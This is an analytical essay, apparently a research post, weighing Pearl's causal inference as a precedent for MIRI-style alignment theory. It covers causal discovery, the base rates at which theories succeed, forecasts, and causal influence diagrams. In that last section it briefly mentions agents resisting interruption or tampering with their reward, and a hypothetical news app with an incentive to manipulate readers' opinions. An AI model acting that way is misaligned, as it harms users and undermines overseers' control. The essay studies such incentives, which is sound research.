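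One of MIRI's own examples of progress concerned "superrationality", Douglas Hofstadter's idea that two people who reason alike should cooperate even when each would gain by cheating. Patrick LaVictoire and others formalized this idea for programs that can read each other's code. Suppose each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Let C be the statement that both cooperate. If C has a proof, both programs can find it, so both cooperate and C is true. By Löb's theorem, any statement that provably follows from its own provability is itself provable, so C has a proof and the programs cooperate. MIRI reported in 2013 that some of the engineering had also been done, but the idea has remained a research topic.

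### Testing the premises

Philosophers deserve only part of the credit for the mathematics of causation, because some of it came from researchers with practical problems to solve. Around 1920 the geneticist Sewall Wright used path diagrams to calculate causal effects in linear systems, as a reader noted in a comment on MIRI's essay. Neyman and Fisher worked on farm trials, and Haavelmo on economic policy. Philosophers became important later, when Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines represented interventions by deleting arrows from a graph, where economists had deleted equations.

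The second premise is sound. Pearl's theory specifies when a graph and data determine a causal effect, and the completeness proofs of 2006 settled this for known graphs.

The third premise is right about speed but misleading about accuracy. The PC algorithm takes seconds, but it produced mostly poor graphs in broad simulations, and programs that use no causal theory often did as well on real gene data. Companies have had more success with graphs that people draw or correct, which are useful but aren't what MIRI described.

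It is also doubtful that the step from philosophy to mathematics was harder than the step from mathematics to engineering. The first step did take longer, about 75 years even if we start with Wright instead of the philosophers, whereas engineers have had only 31 years since Pearl published the do-calculus. But the theory of identification was essentially finished by 2012, and most companies that have used the theory since then have taken one or two ideas from it. On this evidence, the second step was at least as hard as MIRI thought the first one was.

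MIRI could reply that the mathematics is incomplete. A proof that an effect is identifiable assumes a correct graph and unlimited data. It doesn't show how to find the graph, and Bottou's team avoided the do-calculus at Bing partly because combining estimated probabilities can amplify their errors. If finding the graph and handling these errors are part of the original question of how we learn causes, nobody has finished the first step. The dispute over whether race can be a variable in an SCM fits this interpretation well. Causal discovery fits it less well, because researchers knew which assumptions failed on real data and still couldn't write a reliable program.

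Either interpretation counts against the fourth premise. An alignment researcher who proves a theorem can't assume that the remaining work is routine.

### Other theories that made a vague idea exact

MIRI chose an example that it already regarded as a success, so the example is weak evidence about how often ambitious theories succeed. Suppose researchers started 20 such theories. At least one success would be almost certain if each theory had a 50% chance of succeeding, and would still have a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, if each had a 5% chance. Being able to name a success therefore favours the 50% estimate over the 5% estimate by only about 1.6 to 1. The ratio would be 10 to 1 if someone had picked one theory at random and found that it had succeeded.

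A better test would be to choose theories by their founders' goals and only then look up the results. The table is a rough start, though all six theories are famous enough to come to mind.

| Theory | Idea it made exact | Date | Notable early use | Use by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff induction | Preferring simple explanations | 1964 | None at scale | Concepts, and approximations for small problems |
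| Public-key cryptography | Secrecy between strangers | 1976 | Web browsers, about 1995 | Most internet traffic |
| Circumscription | Assuming things are normal unless told otherwise | 1980 | None at scale | Related methods in specialized logic software |
| Boosting | Combining weak predictors into a strong one | 1990 | Face detection, 2001 | Standard for predicting from tables |
| Pearl's causal theory | Predicting the effect of an action | 1995 | Bing's auction, about 2012 | Mostly single concepts |
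| Differential privacy | Publishing statistics without exposing individuals | 2006 | US Census commuting map, 2008 | The 2020 US census, Google, Apple |

Three of the six theories in the table became standard tools. If the table omits two forgotten failures for every theory it includes, the success rate falls from 3 in 6 to 3 in 18.

Differential privacy shows why some theories are easier to use than others. A method M for publishing statistics satisfies the definition if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible results,

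P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, adding one person's record can make a result at most 10.5% more likely. For a simple count, an engineer can guarantee this by adding random noise of a known size, whatever the people in the data are like. The theorem's assumptions hold if the engineer writes the program correctly. Cryptographers also design the systems that their theorems describe. With boosting, anyone can check a model on data withheld from training. An analyst who estimates a causal effect from old records usually can't make the assumptions true by design or check the estimate against withheld data.

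Some advocates of alignment theory now prefer cryptography as a precedent. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, hopes for breakthroughs comparable to cryptography's basic building blocks, and its founders include cryptographers who have turned vague concepts into usable definitions. Cryptography is a stronger precedent than Pearl's work on causal inference if safety researchers can design the systems they prove theorems about, but it is weaker for today's models, which developers train without specifying how they work inside. A theory of those models would have to describe systems nobody designed in detail, much as causal inference describes processes nobody designed.

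### Studies of how research pays off

Project Hindsight, a US Defense Department study from the 1960s, traced about 20 weapon systems back to some 700 research and development "events". It classed 9% of the events as science and only 0.3% as science with no practical goal. In 1968 the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, published TRACES, a study of five innovations, including the video recorder and the contraceptive pill. TRACES classed about 70% of the key events behind them as research with no practical mission.

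Much of the difference comes from how far back the studies looked. Hindsight covered about 20 years, and TRACES covered 50 or more. TRACES found that research without a mission peaked between 20 and 30 years before the innovation. Both studies also began with technologies that worked, so they could not count research that led nowhere.

Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones avoided part of this problem in 2017 by linking 4.8 million American patents to 32 million papers. Of the papers with at least one citation, 80% were linked to a patent through a chain of citations, typically two to four steps long. But a chain of citations is weak evidence of use. If only 15% of citations are important, as Valenzuela's team estimated for computational linguistics, and the links are independent, all three citations in a three-step chain would be important about 0.3% of the time. A paper can have many such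 chains, so the share of useful papers could be much higher.

*Science quality and the value of inventions* (Poege, 2019) found that patents are much more likely to cite highly cited papers, and that patents building on such papers are worth more. Pearl's citation counts were therefore a good sign for his theory, but they aren't a good sign for a new theory of agency just because its supporters compare it to his.

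### A small forecast

We can also try to forecast from the methods and systems described in earlier sections. The table covers 27 of them, with closely related methods grouped together.

| Influence of SCM theory | Used by companies or hospitals | Research only, or use unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 2 | 10 |
| Concept | 4 | 3 |
| Mention | 0 | 1 |
| Little or none | 7 | 0 |

The two uses of machinery outside research are Bing's reweighted auction, which barely qualified, and Amazon's network diagnosis, which relied on independence tests from the theory. The other ten are:

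- DoWhy's graph analysis
- Babylon's diagnosis algorithm
- counterfactual fairness
- algorithmic recourse
- the PC algorithm
- causal representation learning
- prompts that lead a language model through PC
- causal abstraction
- mediation analysis of patching
- table models trained on interventions

The concept row lists Microsoft's troubleshooters, Amazon's sales analysis, activation patching and TabPFN as in use, and invariant risk minimization, NOTEARS and CausalCite as research. Counterfactual explanations get a mention. The last row lists A/B tests, Yahoo's replay method, weighted recommendations and rankings, double machine learning, uplift models, fairness audits and the training of language models.

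Laplace's rule of succession turns such counts into a forecast. Suppose that every success rate θ between 0 and 1 seemed equally plausible at first, and that we then saw s successes in n independent trials. The probability that the next trial succeeds is

∫ θ^(s+1) (1 − θ)^(n−s) dθ / ∫ θ^s (1 − θ)^(n−s) dθ = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The result depends heavily on what we call a success:

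| Standard | Successes | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: machinery, in use outside research | 2 of 27 | 3/29 = 10% |
| Middle: concept or machinery, in use outside research | 6 of 27 | 7/29 = 24% |
| Lenient: concept or machinery, anywhere | 19 of 27 | 20/29 = 69% |

The cases are also far from independent. Bottou worked on both the Bing auction and invariant risk minimization, Janzing on both Amazon systems, and Chris Russell on both counterfactual fairness and counterfactual explanations. If every pair of cases had a correlation of 0.3, the 27 cases would provide about as much information as three independent ones (27 / (1 + 26 × 0.3) ≈ 3.1). With three trials and the same success rates, the strict forecast rises to 24% and the lenient one falls to 62%, because the starting assumption has more weight.

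A more serious problem is that all 27 cases concern one theory. They help forecast whether SCMs will turn out to have influenced another machine-learning method, but someone deciding whether to fund alignment theory needs to know whether another *theory* will be useful, and Pearl's work is only one trial of that. Laplace's rule puts the probability that the next theory succeeds at 2/3 if we count Pearl's work as a success and 1/3 if we count it as a failure, so his example can't support a confident forecast in either direction.

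### Clearer concepts or measurable progress

Defenders of foundational work often reply that it can be valuable even if engineers never use its theorems. Nate Soares of MIRI has described the aim as "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without talking nonsense. One of his examples is computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, and in 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly with unlimited computing power. Nobody could run that program, but it showed what practical programs had to approximate.

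John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues more specifically that a rough measure of what we want may stop working once a powerful system optimizes for it, so we need definitions that still hold under such optimization. His main example is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If the mutual information between a message and a secret is zero, no method can extract the secret from the message.

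Causal inference gives defenders of foundational alignment theory some support. Four of the six cases in use outside research are graded as concepts, and mediation theory exposed an error in how interpretability researchers read their patching scores. But mediation theory helped because researchers already had networks to experiment on and scores to correct. It is also easier to credit a concept after the fact than to predict its influence, so the forecast that a theory "will clarify our thinking" is hard to test.

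Critics think researchers should spend more time on existing models. In 2017 Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded MIRI, argued that alignment research based on machine learning looked more promising than MIRI's theory of ideal agents. The case for experiments has become stronger since then. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested AI agents on ten measurable problems, including deception and sycophancy. The agents proposed training methods and tried them on small models, training for about 30 minutes per attempt. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

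A benchmark can show whether a model flatters its users less. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) wants many more such benchmarks but accepts that people must still decide what is worth measuring. Scoring whether a safety method will keep working on smarter models is harder, and Wentworth hopes better definitions will solve that problem. These results therefore strongly support experiments on known failures, but they are a much weaker argument against theory about failures that nobody can yet produce.

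### Causal influence diagrams

One branch of alignment theory uses SCMs directly. Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind and colleagues study causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with decision nodes and utility nodes. An agent chooses the value of a decision node and tries to maximize the value of a utility node. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent knows when it chooses.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) analysed which variables an agent has reason to observe or change. Under its test, an agent may have reason to change any variable that has a directed path to its utility after some irrelevant information links are pruned. Everitt (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objected that this included events an agent could not bring about. Rain increases a taxi's takings, for example, but the choice of route does not affect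 whether it rains. The 2020 paper combined influence diagrams with SCMs to define narrower concepts. One of them, the instrumental control incentive, requires a directed path from the decision to the variable and on to the utility.

In a hypothetical news app, for example, an angry article gets 5 clicks per 100 readers today and a calm one gets 6. The angry article also makes readers more partisan, so those readers click 12 times tomorrow instead of 6.

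| Article | Clicks today | Clicks tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Angry | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| Angry, with opinions as the calm article leaves them | 5 | 6 | 11 |

The app chooses the angry article. The last row is a counterfactual that removes the article's effect on opinions, and its total falls from 17 to 11. The app therefore has an instrumental control incentive over its readers' opinions, along the path article → opinions → clicks. Its designers could instead reward it for the clicks predicted from readers' original opinions. This removes the path, and the app chooses the calm article, which totals 12 against the angry article's 11.

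*Agent Incentives* (2021) proves that the graphical tests for four such concepts are sound and complete for diagrams with one decision. A graph passes the test for an incentive exactly when at least one model with that graph has the incentive, so a designer can rule out any incentive whose test the graph fails, without knowing any of the model's numbers. But the tests can't measure how strong an incentive is, and they require a correct graph. *Agent Incentives* argues that needing a correct graph is a less serious problem here than elsewhere, because designers choose many of the causal relationships themselves. The app's designers do choose its reward, but they still have to know whether articles change opinions.

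These tests use paths and d-separation, so they count as machinery within research. The applications listed in *Agent Incentives* are also theoretical, including work on whether an agent would resist interruption or tamper with its reward. There is little public evidence that a company has changed a deployed system because of such a diagram, though Everitt works at DeepMind, close to people who could use the theory. He and Richens also proved that a sufficiently robust agent must have learned a causal model.

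### MIRI changes its strategy

MIRI no longer puts most of its effort into the research it defended in 2013. In 2017 it moved its main focus to more engineering-heavy work, and in 2020 Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed". In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) said that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its agent foundations team left in June 2024 to work independently. In its newsletter, MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and cofounder Eliezer Yudkowsky had grown pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. By December 2025, MIRI was supporting only a small amount of in-house technical alignment research (MIRI, 2025).

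The push that Soares wrote off was the engineering-heavy one, and the theorists left because MIRI's leaders thought time was short, so neither event shows that agent foundations failed. In a discussion of MIRI's (2025) fundraiser, an employee speaking personally called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk" whose ideas had become basic to discussions of agency, but said that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing. An employee is not a neutral judge, though, and shaping discussions is a more modest result than the engineering that MIRI had promised in its essay.

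### Differences from Pearl's case

Unlike Pearl's work, alignment theory may have a deadline, if it has to be ready before AI systems become too powerful to correct. In a 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks, was nine years away, in about 2032. The mean was 14.6 years. The four theories in the earlier table with a notable early use took about 2, 11, 17 and 19 years to reach it. Work that began in 2013 could take as long as any of them and still be ready by about 2032, but among theories that begin in 2026, only one as quick as differential privacy, which took about two years, would be ready by then.

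A reader who replied to MIRI's strategy update thought this kind of extrapolation was too pessimistic. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had developed original approaches to alignment, and argued that conceptual progress can come suddenly, as it did when Einstein replaced the search for the ether with special relativity. The slow progress so far is less discouraging given how few people were involved. But Einstein's success is another example chosen because it worked, and it was decades before special relativity had any engineering use.

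Feedback is also weaker in alignment. Bing's engineers could lower reserve prices on part of their traffic and compare the result with their prediction. Nobody can run such a check on a theory about systems that don't exist yet. Poor feedback can let a flawed test stay in use, as in causal discovery, where researchers tested their methods for years on simulations that a program could solve by sorting the variables by variance.

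Experts disagree even about which safety experiments are worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a language model. The researchers' estimated agreement before discussing the proposals was 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. It rose to 68% after discussion, when only strongly confident preferences were counted. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores were far apart produced a benchmark of 92 pairs with 77% agreement.

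The best AI model agreed with the experts on 60% of those 92 pairs. Random guessing would have a standard error of about 5 points, so this result is only about two standard errors above chance. The benchmark covers empirical proposals, and judging a new theory of agency would probably be harder for both people and models.

Language models also trail human researchers at proposing research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI-written proposals with papers that researchers later published in 2026. In blind reviews, experts rated the proposals below the papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success. Proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, so they were probably not good ideas that people had overlooked.

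AI is already much better at proving theorems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls it superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of these problems. A month earlier, OpenAI had released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing.

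This could greatly shorten part of the path that MIRI described. It took 11 years for anyone to prove that Pearl's three rules were complete, and an AI system might now prove a comparable theorem in hours. One commenter on MIRI's newsletter wanted to keep agent foundations research going partly so that it would be ready for a period of AI-assisted research. But the do-calculus stayed out of industry after 2006 because companies lacked reliable graphs or could run an experiment instead, not because proofs were missing. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's results, though he expected some to follow once people understood the ideas.

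Faster proofs also don't translate philosophy into mathematics, the step MIRI thought people did worst. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but someone still has to judge whether the definitions capture the original idea. Leech and colleagues pointed out that this still had to be done for OpenAI's machine-checked proofs. The original statements there were already mathematical, and so much less vague than "The AI will not resist correction." In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a discussion of how to recruit mathematicians to alignment, one contributor doubted that anyone could even point newcomers to the parts that need work.
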